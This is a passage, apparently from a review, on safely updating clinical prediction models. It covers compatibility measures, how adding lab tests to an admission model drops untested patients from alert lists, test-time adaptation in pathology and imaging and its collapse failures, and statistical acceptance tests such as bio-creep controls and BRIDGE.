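rank-based compatibility = pairs that both versions order correctly ÷ pairs that the old version orders correctly.

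Take four invented patients, two of whom needed intensive care.

| Patient | Needed intensive care | Old risk | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 40% | 20% |
| B | Yes | 20% | 40% |
| C | No | 30% | 30% |
| D | No | 10% | 10% |

There are four pairs to check: A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D. The old version orders all of them correctly except B and C. The new version corrects that pair but gets A and C wrong. Both versions have an AUROC of 3/4 and an average predicted risk of 25%. The new version keeps two of the three pairs that the old one ordered correctly, so the compatibility is 2/3. With an alert threshold of 35%, patient A loses an alert they needed and patient B gains one.

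AUROC sets only a floor for compatibility. If the new version is at least as accurate as the old, the lowest possible value is

(old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) ÷ old AUROC.

The four-patient example is exactly at this floor. For an update that raises AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85, the floor is 0.81, so the new version could reverse almost a fifth of the pairs that the old version ranked correctly.

Ötles and colleagues tested their measure on models that predicted death in hospital for 8,577 intensive care patients. They fitted the old version to 1,000 patients and the updates to 5,000 others. When they chose among ordinary updates for both accuracy and compatibility, the selected update had a compatibility of 0.947, meaning that it lost 53 of every 1,000 pairs of patients that the old version had ordered correctly. Adding a training penalty for reversing such pairs raised compatibility to 0.966, or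 34 pairs lost per 1,000. AUROC was 0.009 lower, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011.

The argument for compatibility is that doctors learn when they can rely on a model and do not expect new mistakes in familiar cases. But the researchers did not test this on doctors, and they say nobody yet knows what counts as a good compatibility score. An update that copied the old model would score a perfect 1 without fixing any mistakes, so an acceptance test should also count how many of the old model's mistakes the update fixes.

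### Adding blood tests in the emergency department

The updates described so far kept the same inputs. Adding inputs, called extension, is also a standard way to update a model, according to the review *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to patients who lack the new data in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*.

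The study used 78,475 emergency department visits to a US academic hospital. Three hours after each patient arrived, the main model predicted whether they would be admitted. Its original inputs included age, sex, urgency and vital signs. The update added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then. The researchers compared this update with ordinary retraining, which used the same new patients but only the original inputs. They then put the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk on an alert list.

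| | Hospital 1: ordinary retraining | Hospital 1: tests added | Hospital 2: ordinary retraining | Hospital 2: tests added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.767 | 0.802 | 0.768 | 0.805 |
| Admitted patients on the list | 35.9% | 38.4% | 37.8% | 40.6% |
| Admitted patients without tests on the list | 18.8% | 4.2% | 22.6% | 4.9% |

At the first hospital, each test set had about 889 admitted patients without laboratory results. Ordinary retraining put 167 of them on the list, and the update put only 38. For each untested patient it dropped, the update added about three admitted patients who had been tested. The team wrote down its predictions for the second hospital before training any model on its 100,000 stays. It had also predicted the loss at the first hospital before running the admission experiment, after seeing a similar pattern for another outcome. These advance predictions make a chance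 finding unlikely.

The limited length of the list did not cause the problem. With a fixed risk threshold instead, the update flagged 23.2% of all visits, compared with 20.0% after retraining, but still caught only 5.8% of admitted patients without tests. Models based on decision trees had the same problem.

One could argue that the update ranked patients correctly. Only 23% of untested patients were admitted, compared with about 49% of the others. Ordinary retraining had predicted an average risk of 34% for untested patients, so some of them were on the list because their risk was overestimated. The update lowered that average to 27%. It also made the list more accurate, as 86% of alerts were for patients who were admitted, up from 80%.

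However, doctors have already begun to investigate the patients they have tested. An alert about someone nobody has examined closely may be more useful, just as CHARTwatch's alerts probably mattered most when staff had not expected them. Siddappa and colleagues make this point but say it needs a prospective study. They also note that doctors may order tests because they already expect to admit the patient, in which case the update partly predicts what the doctors have already decided.

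The team also predicted a more clinical outcome, admission to intensive care or death. At the first hospital, the 5% of patients ranked highest by the model included 22.7% of critically ill untested patients after the update, compared with 30.7% after retraining. Each test set had only about 24 of these patients, so the difference is about two people. At the second hospital, the top 10% included 31.2% after the update and 38.4% after retraining.

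In both this study and the diabetes study, the researchers simulated the updates on old records, so they could count missed alerts but could not show that any patient came to harm.

### Why untested patients lost their places

In a linear model, a patient's score is a weighted sum:

score = old weights × old inputs + indicator weight × (1 if tested, 0 if not) + test weights × test results + a constant.

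For a patient without tests, the second and third terms are zero, so the order of two untested patients can change only if the weights on the old inputs change. These weights are the same for every patient, and the software estimates them mostly from patients who have tests.

The weight on age changed most, falling from 0.55 to 0.41. Older patients were more likely to have tests, and the results probably carried some of the information that age had provided before. Untested patients have no results to replace that information. Suppose one untested patient is two standard deviations older than average, which used to add 2 × 0.55 = 1.10 to the score. Another untested patient is of average age but has a fast heart rate that adds 0.90 (an invented figure). Before the update, the older patient ranks higher. After it, age adds only 0.82 and the younger patient ranks higher, although neither has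 a new measurement.

Shared weights explain why the untested patients were reordered among themselves, but only partly explain why they fell behind the tested ones. To separate the causes, the team built versions of the update with only some of the new data. The table shows the results for admission at the first hospital. Flipped pairs are pairs of untested patients that the original model ordered correctly but the new version did not.

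| What the update added | Flipped pairs | Admitted patients without tests on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary retraining) | 4.0% | 18.8% |
| Random numbers in place of results | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| Only whether the patient had tests | 4.1% | 9.6% |
| Only the results | 5.7% | 11.6% |
| Both | 5.7% | 4.2% |

The test results caused the extra flips, as the shared weights would suggest. Most of the loss in alerts came from the indicator, because the model learned that patients without tests are usually less ill. But removing the indicator would not reliably prevent the loss. When the team predicted intensive care or death, the test results alone caused all of the loss, although the small number of patients makes that finding less certain.

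A reviewer who saw only the overall figures would probably have approved this update, because it had a higher AUROC, better calibration among untested patients and a more accurate list. A reviewer who compared patients by race or sex could also have missed the problem, because untested patients lost alerts in every group while tested patients gained them. The losses were still uneven. At the second hospital, Black patients were the least likely to have had tests, and the share of untested, admitted Black patients who were on the list fell from 14.9% to 1.6%.

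### Separate alert thresholds

Changing the model did not solve the problem. Training with the compatibility penalty raised the share of admitted, untested patients on the first hospital's list from 4.2% to 11.3%. Using the old model for untested patients and the new one for tested patients raised it to 13.9%. That approach keeps the old model's order among untested patients, so their compatibility is perfect, but tested patients still move above them on the list.

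The successful remedy kept the updated scores but changed the alerts by ranking tested and untested patients separately, which in effect gave each group its own threshold. The researchers gave untested patients about 6% of the places on the list, the same share as after ordinary retraining, and filled the rest with tested patients.

At the first hospital, separate thresholds restored the share of admitted, untested patients who were on the list to 18.7%. The list still included 38.1% of all admitted patients, slightly below the 38.4% for the update without separate thresholds. At the second hospital, the list with separate thresholds included 22.4% of admitted, untested patients and 40.1% of all admitted patients. For untested patients at the first hospital who went to intensive care or died, separate thresholds recovered most of the loss, and the list included 27.8% of them.

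The method does not determine how many places untested patients should get. Keeping their previous share also preserves any unfairness in the old list. When the team doubled that share at the first hospital, the list included 32.2% of admitted, untested patients and 37.2% of all admitted patients. Some hospitals might well prefer this, since it finds far more of the untested patients who are admitted, while the share of all admitted patients found falls by about one percentage point. The choice depends on what staff do with an alert and how useful it is for each group, neither of which can be determined from the model's accuracy.

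A fixed share for untested patients as a whole can also hide differences among them. At the first hospital, separate thresholds caught 11.7% of untested, admitted Black patients, up from 3.9% with the plain update but below the 14.2% caught after ordinary retraining.

### Choosing which patients to compare

Software could count flips, measure compatibility and compare alert lists for every update. It can also search for poorly served groups that nobody specified in advance, which is the aim of *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026). But according to the paper, whether a difference is unfair depends on the model's intended use and on ethical and clinical considerations.

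The usual fairness checks group patients by race, sex or age, not by whether they have had blood tests. Siddappa and colleagues found the problem by asking which patients would lack the new input. Once someone has thought of this question, a hospital can add it to an automatic test for all future updates.

An acceptance test that only requires smaller gaps between groups could approve the wrong update. In the surgical study by Davis and colleagues, the pneumonia model ended up with a smaller calibration gap between the sexes when nobody updated it, but only because its calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women. The test therefore needs a minimum standard for each group as well as a limit on the gap.

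Even with a sensible rule, the data may be inconclusive. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, explain that small samples make gaps look larger than they are. Two groups with the same true rate will almost never have the same rate in a sample, and a difference in either direction counts as a gap. In one of their examples, the old model has no gap and the update creates one of five percentage points. With 500 patients in one group and 2,000 in the other, the old model appears on average to have a gap of two points, so the audit measures an increase of only three. Averaging over more periods of the same size would make this underestimate look more certain.

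The study also simulated 2,000 audits of sensitivity gaps, each covering ten periods with 1,250 cases per period. An audit was conclusive if its result indicated whether the gap had changed by more than half a percentage point. One standard way of calculating the uncertainty gave 78 correct conclusions and three wrong ones, leaving 96% of audits inconclusive. Another, applied to the same data, left 79% inconclusive and gave 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones, including 13 that indicated a smaller gap when there had been no such reduction. A hospital that automates this check has to decide beforehand what happens to an update when the audit is inconclusive. Blocking every such update will often keep an outdated model in use, while allowing them all means the check will rarely stop anything.

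## Medical imaging: models that adapt without labels

Every update described so far relied on recorded outcomes as labels. A model that reads X-rays or tissue slides often has to work without labels, because each one is an expert's opinion of the image that someone has to pay for. Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, from the incoming images alone. The drift detector in Toronto also worked without labels, but it only raised an alarm.

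### New scanners and scarce labels

Pathologists usually examine thin slices of tissue stained with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. The same tissue can look different in another laboratory, or in the same laboratory on another day. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) attributes these differences to variation in staining protocols, dye concentrations, tissue processing and scanners.

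Such differences can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) tested a model that identifies how a tissue sample was preserved. The model correctly classified 89% of slides from its home site and 81% of slides from another scanner by the same manufacturer. At two hospitals with scanners from other manufacturers, accuracy fell to 56% and 50%. The AUROC at both was still 0.72, so the model could rank slides to some extent, and a new threshold might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

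Retraining a model for each scanner would require labelled images from that scanner. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) calls this expensive, slow and often impractical.

Sometimes correcting the image is enough. Stain normalisation adjusts a slide's colours to match a reference. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026), large models trained on tissue images averaged 94.0% accuracy on colour-corrected images and 86.9% on uncorrected ones. If the correction is a fixed formula, a hospital can test it once and approve it together with the model.

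### How Tent adjusts a model

Much of the later work builds on a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*. A neural network for images has many layers, and between them normalisation layers rescale each internal signal:

output = γ × (signal − mean) / standard deviation + β.

Normally the mean and standard deviation come from the training images, and the scale γ and shift β stay as they were at the end of training. When a batch of new images arrives, Tent recalculates the mean and standard deviation from that batch and makes its predictions. It then measures how unsure the predictions are, using entropy:

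H = −Σ p(c) × log p(c),

where p(c) is the predicted probability of class c and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes and natural logarithms, H is 0.69 when the model gives each class 50% and 0 when it is certain. Tent calculates which small changes to γ and β would reduce the batch's entropy, and makes them. They take effect from the next batch, and the cycle repeats for as long as images arrive. γ and β make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed.

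Tent is based on the assumption that a more confident model will be more accurate. Wang and colleagues had found that confident predictions were more often right and that damaged images made a model less confident. On photographs with added noise, blur and similar defects, recalculating the means and standard deviations alone gave an error rate of 49.9%, and Tent reduced it to 44.0%. But when they applied a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

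### A wrong answer that becomes confident

Suppose a model scores four patches of tissue from a new hospital and calls a patch tumour if its probability of being tumour is at least 50%. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that Tent can change only one number, a shift added to every patch's log-odds of tumour.

| Patch | Truth | Tumour probability before | Tumour probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
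| A | Normal | 18% | 5% |
| B | Normal | 27% | 8% |
| C | Tumour | 45% | 15% |
| D | Tumour | 73% | 38% |

Reducing entropy pushes each patch's probability away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. For a patch with log-odds z and probability p, the push is z × p × (1 − p). This gives −0.22 for A, −0.20 for B, −0.05 for C and +0.20 for D. The total is −0.27, so the shared shift moves all four towards normal. The last column shows the probabilities after the log-odds drop by 1.5.

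The model was wrong about C with 55% confidence and is now wrong with 85% confidence. It was right about D and is now wrong. Average entropy has fallen from 0.58 to 0.39, so the adaptation succeeded by Tent's measure, although the model no longer finds any tumours. AUROC would not show the damage either, because the patches are still ranked in the same order.

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, found the same process in breast tissue from five hospitals, where about half of the patches contained tumour. A model trained at hospital 2 classified 37% of patches at hospital 4 as tumour, and entropy minimisation raised this to 48%, close to the true share. At hospital 5, the same model classified only 15% as tumour, and adaptation reduced this to zero. The change of hospital had already moved many tumour patches across the model's decision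 boundary into the normal group, and adaptation then drew that group closer together. Researchers call it collapse when a model ends up giving nearly every image the same answer.

### Batches, order and memory

A batch with unusually many diseased patients can distort the normalised signal before Tent adjusts γ or β. Suppose an internal signal is 10 in normal tissue and 20 in tumour. In an evenly mixed batch, the mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 5, so tumour patches are normalised to +1. If nine patches in ten are tumour, the mean is 19 and the standard deviation is 3, so tumour patches are normalised to only +0.33. A laboratory could produce such a batch by scanning all the slides from its cancer clinic together.

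*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists small batches, uneven class order and mixtures of different shifts as conditions under which adaptation can fail or do harm. Much of the instability came from normalising across a batch. Networks that normalise each image separately were more stable, but they could still collapse.

Nielen and colleagues tested these conditions on damaged photographs in 1,000 classes. ROID, a more elaborate relative of Tent, classified 46.8% correctly in the standard test. Its accuracy fell to 2.7% when the classes arrived in an uneven order and to 0.1%, no better than guessing, when the photographs came one at a time. With a different type of network, the uneven order raised ROID's accuracy from 64.6% to 86.4%, but its accuracy on single photographs was again 0.1%. Hospitals often process scans one at a time, so a good result on large, shuffled batches is weak evidence of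 how well a method will work there.

How a model handles mixed data matters to a hospital with several scanners. In the same tests, Tent raised one network's accuracy from 39.8% to 51.9% when the images had one kind of damage at a time. When 15 kinds were mixed, accuracy fell to 33.1%, below the original 39.8%.

Mistakes can also build up, because each batch starts from the settings that the last one left. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, warns of this and cites evidence that adapting to very uncertain images can hurt performance. A model can lose earlier abilities too. For example, a model that had adapted to one scanner for months might do worse when an older scanner came back from repair. Guan and colleagues point out that such forgetting affects future patients who resemble the forgotten cases, and that rare conditions and small groups are at risk.

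### Results on medical images

*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that adaptation can help. It tested 20 methods for segmentation, which means outlining an organ or lesion, on seven kinds of medical image. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The table shows six of the seven tasks.

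| Task | Dice, no adaptation | Dice, Tent | Methods that raised Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, CT | 0.660 | 0.692 | 20 of 20 |
| Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | 0.481 | 0.555 | 19 of 20 |
| Lungs, chest X-ray | 0.909 | 0.933 | 18 of 20 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.895 | 0.902 | 16 of 20 |
| Melanoma, skin photographs | 0.853 | 0.856 | 9 of 20 |
| Bowel tissue, pathology | 0.803 | 0.789 | 6 of 20 |

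On the seventh task, brain tumours in MRI, Tent improved the outlines of two tumour regions but worsened the outline of the whole tumour. On liver scans, Tent raised the Dice score, but HD95, which measures how far the worst parts of an outline stray from the correct one, worsened from 13.9 to 23.1. A test that checked only Dice would have passed this change.

The most successful method, SFDA-FSM, had the highest Dice score on five of the seven tasks. It replaces the components of the incoming image that carry its broad appearance and, like the other methods in its group, doesn't change the segmentation model. On ultrasound it raised Dice from 0.481 to 0.833, which is surprisingly high because the model scored only 0.722 on images from its home dataset. Other researchers should repeat the result before a hospital relies on it.

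Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *MedAdaptAgent*. They ran ten tests, once each, of segmentation models moved to new sites. Tent improved results in three tests, worsened them in six and made no difference in one, where the model had failed completely. It raised Dice from 0.383 to 0.707 on one set of retinal photographs but cut it from 0.723 to 0.324 on abdominal scans. Average Dice across the ten tests fell from 0.483 to 0.457. EATA, a variant that skips unreliable images and limits forgetting, lowered the average to 0.277.

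A higher average can also hide failures at some hospitals. In the breast tissue tests, Tent raised average accuracy from 87.4% to 87.9%, counting normal and tumour patches equally, but for a substantial share of hospital pairs, accuracy collapsed to about 50%, the same as guessing. Nielen and colleagues prevented this by giving less weight to images in whichever class the model predicted most often. In the example of four patches, each patch that the model calls normal would get a weight of 0.67 and the one it calls tumour a weight of 2, which is enough to reverse the shift. The correction raised average accuracy to 96.5%, and no hospital pair collapsed.

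This is a clear success, but it weights the two classes equally, and about half the test images showed tumour. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may work less well when the classes are uneven, and screening finds very few cancers. On mammograms, accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62.7%, which is still poor.

Bahumanya and colleagues found hardly any benefit from adaptation. Their 2,958 runs compared sixteen methods with an unadapted baseline on two pathology datasets, using five types of network. No method improved the average AUROC by more than 0.001, and the worst, T3A, reduced it by 0.134. One of the datasets came from the same five hospitals as the breast tissue study, but Tent showed no sign of widespread collapse. The starting models were different, and each run adapted on 15,000 patches per hospital, compared with an average of about 73,000 in Nielen and colleagues'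 study. A short trial might therefore miss a collapse that would come later.

The pathology study also tested heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a prediction and which reviewers might find reassuring. In 54 runs, AUROC was stable but calibration became clearly worse. T3A and another method, LAME, accounted for 51 of these runs. Both leave the main network unchanged and alter only its final predictions. Neither changes the heat maps, so a pathologist who compared the maps before and after adaptation would have found nothing wrong. On one type of network, Tent changed the maps considerably but had almost no average effect on accuracy or calibration.

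### No single version to approve

Nielen and colleagues used batches of 32, so a model that adapted to 73,000 patches went through about 2,300 versions. No committee could review them one by one, and it would be hard to say which version the hospital had approved. A patient's result can also depend on whose images were in the same batch and whose came before. If a technician scans the same slide again a week later, the result may differ even though nobody has released an update.

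To investigate a mistake, the hospital would need the exact settings that produced it. With Tent, it could save γ, β, the means and the standard deviations for every batch without using much storage, because they are a tiny part of the model.

A hospital could approve the adaptation rule instead of each version. According to Yu and colleagues, such a rule has to specify which parameters may change, by how much, and when the model must revert. Bahumanya and colleagues also want developers to report the batch size, the number of adjustment steps and how the images arrive. Reviewers could then ask for tests on difficult sequences, such as single scans, two scanners in alternation, or batches made up almost entirely of tumours. These tests should measure the model's performance at the end of the sequence as well as on average. Nielen and colleagues held out 20% of the images for this final measurement,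 because accuracy during adaptation can hide a late collapse.

Software can run all of these tests, but someone has to know which sequences the hospital will produce. A laboratory manager might know, for example, that the cancer clinic's slides arrive together on Tuesdays, and this may not be recorded in the image files.

The approval problem mostly disappears if the method treats each image separately. *T3* (2025) blends fixed models in proportions that it calculates for each image, so other patients do not affect the result. On four kinds of medical image, its accuracy was within one percentage point of a version that calculated the proportions for 32 images at a time. Reviewers could approve the fixed models and the blending formula, and anyone could use them to reproduce a result from the image alone.

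### Resets, abstention and labelled checks

Returning to the approved version every night would stop errors from building up for longer than a day, but one bad batch could still do damage before the reset. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) proposes resetting when the model shows a sign of collapse. The software regularly reclassifies a small bank of stored examples and resets the model if too many fall into one class.

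Counting how often the model gives each answer on new patients is simpler, and would have caught the collapse at hospital 5 almost immediately. This check takes longer where disease is rare. If a working model flags 1% of scans, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that it will flag none of the next 300, so the hospital would need several hundred scans to be confident that the model had stopped finding disease.

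*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a more general alarm that tracks an adapting model's likely errors without labels. It was not much slower than an alarm that used labels, but the delay may still be too long where late detection is harmful. The alarm also depends on an assumption that nobody can verify without labelled data.

Another safeguard is to have the model abstain from unfamiliar cases and send them to a clinician, as Bilionis and colleagues did with the diabetes model. Adaptation can undermine this if the software relies on the adapted model's confidence. Suppose the software refers any patch the model classifies with less than 70% confidence to a pathologist. In the example of four patches, it would have referred C, the only patch the model got wrong, before adaptation. Afterwards it would refer D and let C through, because the model would have 85% confidence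 in the wrong answer for C. The software should take its confidence from the unadapted model, or use a separate measure of how unusual the image is. With a new scanner, though, every image may be unusual, in which case the software would refer them all to the pathologist.

Gu and colleagues show how hard it is to judge updates without any labels. When they chose the version with the lowest entropy, they replaced nine of their ten models and made five worse. They also had a language model compare the old and new outlines on up to six images, but used alone, this method also selected harmful updates. When they required several such signals to agree, the software accepted two updates, both beneficial, and declined the other eight, including one in which Tent would have raised Dice from 0.089 to 0.237. A radiologist would probably judge the outlines more accurately, but that amounts to labelling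 a few images.

Even a small labelled sample helps, though it is not fully reliable. In another test, the researchers selected a model version four times for each of 13 classification tasks, each time using a different sample of 12 to 18 labelled images. Picking the version with the highest score on the sample harmed performance in 13 of 52 decisions. Requiring evidence that the new version beat the original reduced the harmful decisions to nine and the worst AUROC loss from 0.343 to 0.184. A minimum performance standard is also useful. In one prostate test, Tent raised the AUROC from 0.479 to 0.508, which is still little better than chance.

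A hospital that can obtain labelled images may do better to train on them than to use them only for checking. With 20 labelled images per site, the average Dice score in the ten segmentation tests was 0.527 when the software could use them only to choose among versions adapted without labels, and 0.774 when it could also train on them. With training, no model ended up worse than the original. These figures may overstate the method's performance, because slices from one patient could appear in both the training and test images. Still, 20 images are not many to label, and training on them produces a fixed version that somebody can approve.

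These evaluations all used stored research images, and none documents an authorised medical device that adapts in this way. Guan and colleagues report that the FDA had listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices by March 2025, but that total does not show whether any of them changes itself between batches.

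## Statistical acceptance tests as an alternative to human review

A hospital with reliable labels can replace the reviewer with an acceptance test. Someone writes the rule once, for example that AUROC may not drop by more than 0.01, and software applies it to every candidate update. The test takes little effort to repeat and applies the same standard every time. A simple rule would have stopped the quarterly lung transplant refits, but a rule that still protects patients after many updates is harder to write.

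### Small losses that add up

Most acceptance tests allow a small drop in performance, because measurements vary by chance. A rule that required every update to score at least as well as the deployed model would reject about half of the updates that are exactly as good.

Suppose a hospital accepts any update whose AUROC is at most 0.01 lower than that of the model it replaces. The deployed model has an AUROC of 0.80, and the first update passes with 0.79. The hospital compares the second update with the first, so 0.78 passes too. If the hospital retrains every month, the AUROC can fall to 0.70 in ten months even though every update met the rule.

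Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this decline, known as bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The term comes from drug trials. A non-inferiority trial only has to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, so if each new drug becomes the comparison for the next, treatment can slowly get worse. The researchers consider the risk greater for software because developers can change it quickly and easily.

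A fall to 0.70 in ten steps is the worst case, and its likelihood depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule uses only the measured loss, an update with a true loss of 0.01 passes about half the time. Under a stricter rule, which requires the data to exclude a loss above 0.01 at the 5% level, the same update passes about one time in 20. But with enough patients, an update that loses 0.005 will nearly always pass even the stricter rule, and 20 such updates also take the model from 0.80 to 0.70.

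Software can get worse on two measures even if every update passes a test of both. Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls by more than a set margin and at least one of them rises. One of their examples is ContaCT, software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. Suppose the margin is five percentage points and one update lowers ContaCT's sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises its specificity by 1.25, and the next does the reverse. Both updates would pass, but together they would reduce its sensitivity to 85.75% and its specificity to 87.75%.

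### Comparing an update with every earlier version

The simplest remedy is to compare each update with the original model. This limits the total loss but does not protect later improvements. If retraining has raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85, an update that lowers it to 0.79 would still pass. Feng and colleagues therefore propose requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

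Repeated testing causes a second problem. If a developer submits 15 unacceptable updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 54%. The proposed policy therefore sets an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals within a window of rounds. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 over 15 rounds. Splitting that evenly would mean testing each candidate at roughly the 1% level instead of 5%. The software compares a candidate with the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure, so extra comparisons do not use up more of the budget. It uses only data collected after the candidate was submitted, and it can delay a test for several rounds to collect data from more patients. As old tests drop out of the window, their share of the budget becomes available again. With an unlimited window, the budget would eventually run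 out and hardly any update could pass.

A second version of the policy grants extra budget each time an update proves better than the last proven improvement. Approval alone does not earn more budget, because a developer could gain repeated approvals by switching between two nearly equal models. The researchers had commercial motives in mind, since drug companies have made trivial changes to their products to extend patents.

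They simulated the policies 50 times in each of several scenarios, with a margin of five points. In the first column of the table, the developer keeps proposing slightly worse models, as in the ContaCT example. In the second, the proposals improve for 15 rounds and then alternate between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the developer retrains the same model on a growing dataset from an unchanging population. The values in the table are sensitivities, and specificity showed a similar pattern.

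| Policy | Worsening proposals, at the end | Rising and falling proposals, at the end | Growing data, average over 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Accept everything | No better than chance | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Compare with deployed model | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Compare with original model | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Compare with all earlier versions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

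Comparing only with the deployed model failed in the first scenario, and comparing only with the original failed in the second. Comparing with all earlier versions worked in both. The version with extra budget performed almost identically.

The third column shows the harm from delaying updates. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95, but those with a test took longer to get there. Averaged over the 40 rounds, sensitivity was ten points lower under the strictest test than when every update was released immediately, which is the same kind of harm that a slow committee causes.

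The delay comes from waiting for outcomes. Suppose an update is exactly as sensitive as the deployed model, and the two disagree about 10% of the patients who deteriorate. To have a 90% chance of showing that sensitivity has not fallen by more than five percentage points, the test needs about 340 deteriorations. If 5% of patients deteriorate, that means 6,900 patients, or more than a year and a half of admissions on a ward the size of CHARTwatch's. Testing on past records not used for training would be faster, but it would only show how the update performs on past patients.

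### When the patients change

The policy's guarantee assumes that the population stays the same, whereas hospitals often retrain because it has changed. Feng and colleagues tested the policy when this assumption did not hold. It still controlled errors when all versions got better or worse together, but failed when their ranking changed over time. In the simulation where it failed, every candidate was worse than the deployed model on average but better at certain times, and the policy sometimes approved one at such a time. Average sensitivity over 100 rounds was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for a model that was never updated. By the end of the simulation, sensitivity was 0.63 with the policy and 0.77 without updates.

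The researchers advise checking that the performance ranking of the versions is reasonably stable before relying on the policy. The ranking may be unstable during an epidemic. For example, a model retrained on the first wave of COVID-19 could perform better than the old one in April and worse in August. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) begins with this weakness and argues for approval methods that work while the data are changing.

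Another approach is to restrict what the software may change. In their 2022 paper on quality improvement, Feng and colleagues describe online recalibration, in which software continually adjusts a small formula, such as an intercept and a slope, applied to the output of a fixed model. Statisticians can derive how such a formula will behave, which is much harder for a neural network that keeps retraining. Because recalibration with a positive slope does not change how patients rank by risk, no series of these updates can lower the AUROC on a given group of patients.

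The predicted risks can still be inaccurate for months, because guarantees for online methods usually cover only long-run averages. The same paper rates the guarantees for online recalibration as medium and those for repeated acceptance tests as strong, but both ratings assume that the incoming patients represent an unchanging target population. Online recalibration also cannot repair a model that has become worse at ranking patients. A broader version, logistic revision, adds to the formula some of the inputs most likely to drift, which can improve or worsen the ranking.

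### Choosing and judging on different patients

Selection bias can also make an acceptance test fail at the first update if developers used the same patients to choose the candidate. Suppose they try ten candidates, all exactly as good as the deployed model, so that each has an even chance of scoring higher by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one scores higher, and the highest-scoring one will on average appear about 1.5 standard errors better than it is.

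*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026), a single-author preprint from October 2026, measured how often accepted updates were false improvements, meaning they did no better than the deployed model on a separate set of cases. Across five collections of data, when any measured gain was enough for acceptance, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates were false improvements. The share was 38% to 64% among updates with a measured gain of half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% among those with a gain above two points.

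BRIDGE is an acceptance test designed to block these updates. In its standard form, it splits 1,800 labelled cases that the models were not fitted to into three groups of 600. For each group, the software uses the other two groups to pick the best of 173 candidates, then compares that candidate with the deployed model on the group it left out. This method, called cross-fitting, prevents the software from judging a candidate on the same cases it used to choose it. The software then pools the three comparisons to calculate the gain.

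BRIDGE then estimates how much of the gain could be due to chance. It draws 20,000 random samples from the pooled results and recalculates the gain each time. The bootstrap lower bound is the value that 95% of these gains exceed. BRIDGE accepts the update only if the lower bound is above a margin of 0.005. It then repeats the selection on all 1,800 cases, so the released version may differ from the ones it tested.

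The main clinical measure in the study was net benefit, which here values one true positive as much as four false positives:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives ÷ 4) ÷ number of patients.

Suppose a candidate finds 35 more sick patients than the deployed model among 1,800, along with 80 more false alarms. The gain is (35 − 20) ÷ 1,800, or 0.0083, and the lower bound is about 0.003. The improvement is probably real, but BRIDGE rejects the candidate because the lower bound is below the margin. If the candidate found 50 more sick patients instead of 35, with the same false alarms, the gain would be 0.0167 and the lower bound about 0.010, so BRIDGE would accept it.

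### Twelve clinical tasks

Sunaryono tried the method on 12 tasks from six sources. Eight used US health surveys to predict which diagnoses people reported, such as asthma or a past stroke. The other four concerned mammograms, a trial of HIV treatment, deaths from COVID-19 in Mexico and deaths in intensive care. Each task had 200 trials with different random samples, giving 2,400 decisions. The table groups the accepted updates by their actual gain in net benefit on the separate cases. Some counts are worked out from the paper's percentages.

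| | Accept any measured gain | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Updates accepted | 2,266 | 1,199 |
| No gain or a loss (false improvements) | 453 (20.0%) | 0 |
| Gain of up to 0.005 | About 315 | About 1 |
| Gain above 0.005 | About 1,500 | About 1,200 |

BRIDGE blocked every false improvement, but it also rejected about 300 updates with a gain above the margin, a fifth of all those that the simpler rule accepted. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false improvement does. Many false improvements probably made little difference to accuracy, though they would still have changed which patients were flagged.

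The result is less general than one might expect from 2,400 decisions. Three of the survey tasks (kidney disease, stroke and coronary heart disease) produced 374 of the 453 false improvements. When Sunaryono compared the six sources instead of the 12 tasks, the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). An earlier run on the same tasks, with a different main measure and half as many trials, had failed the study's own standard.

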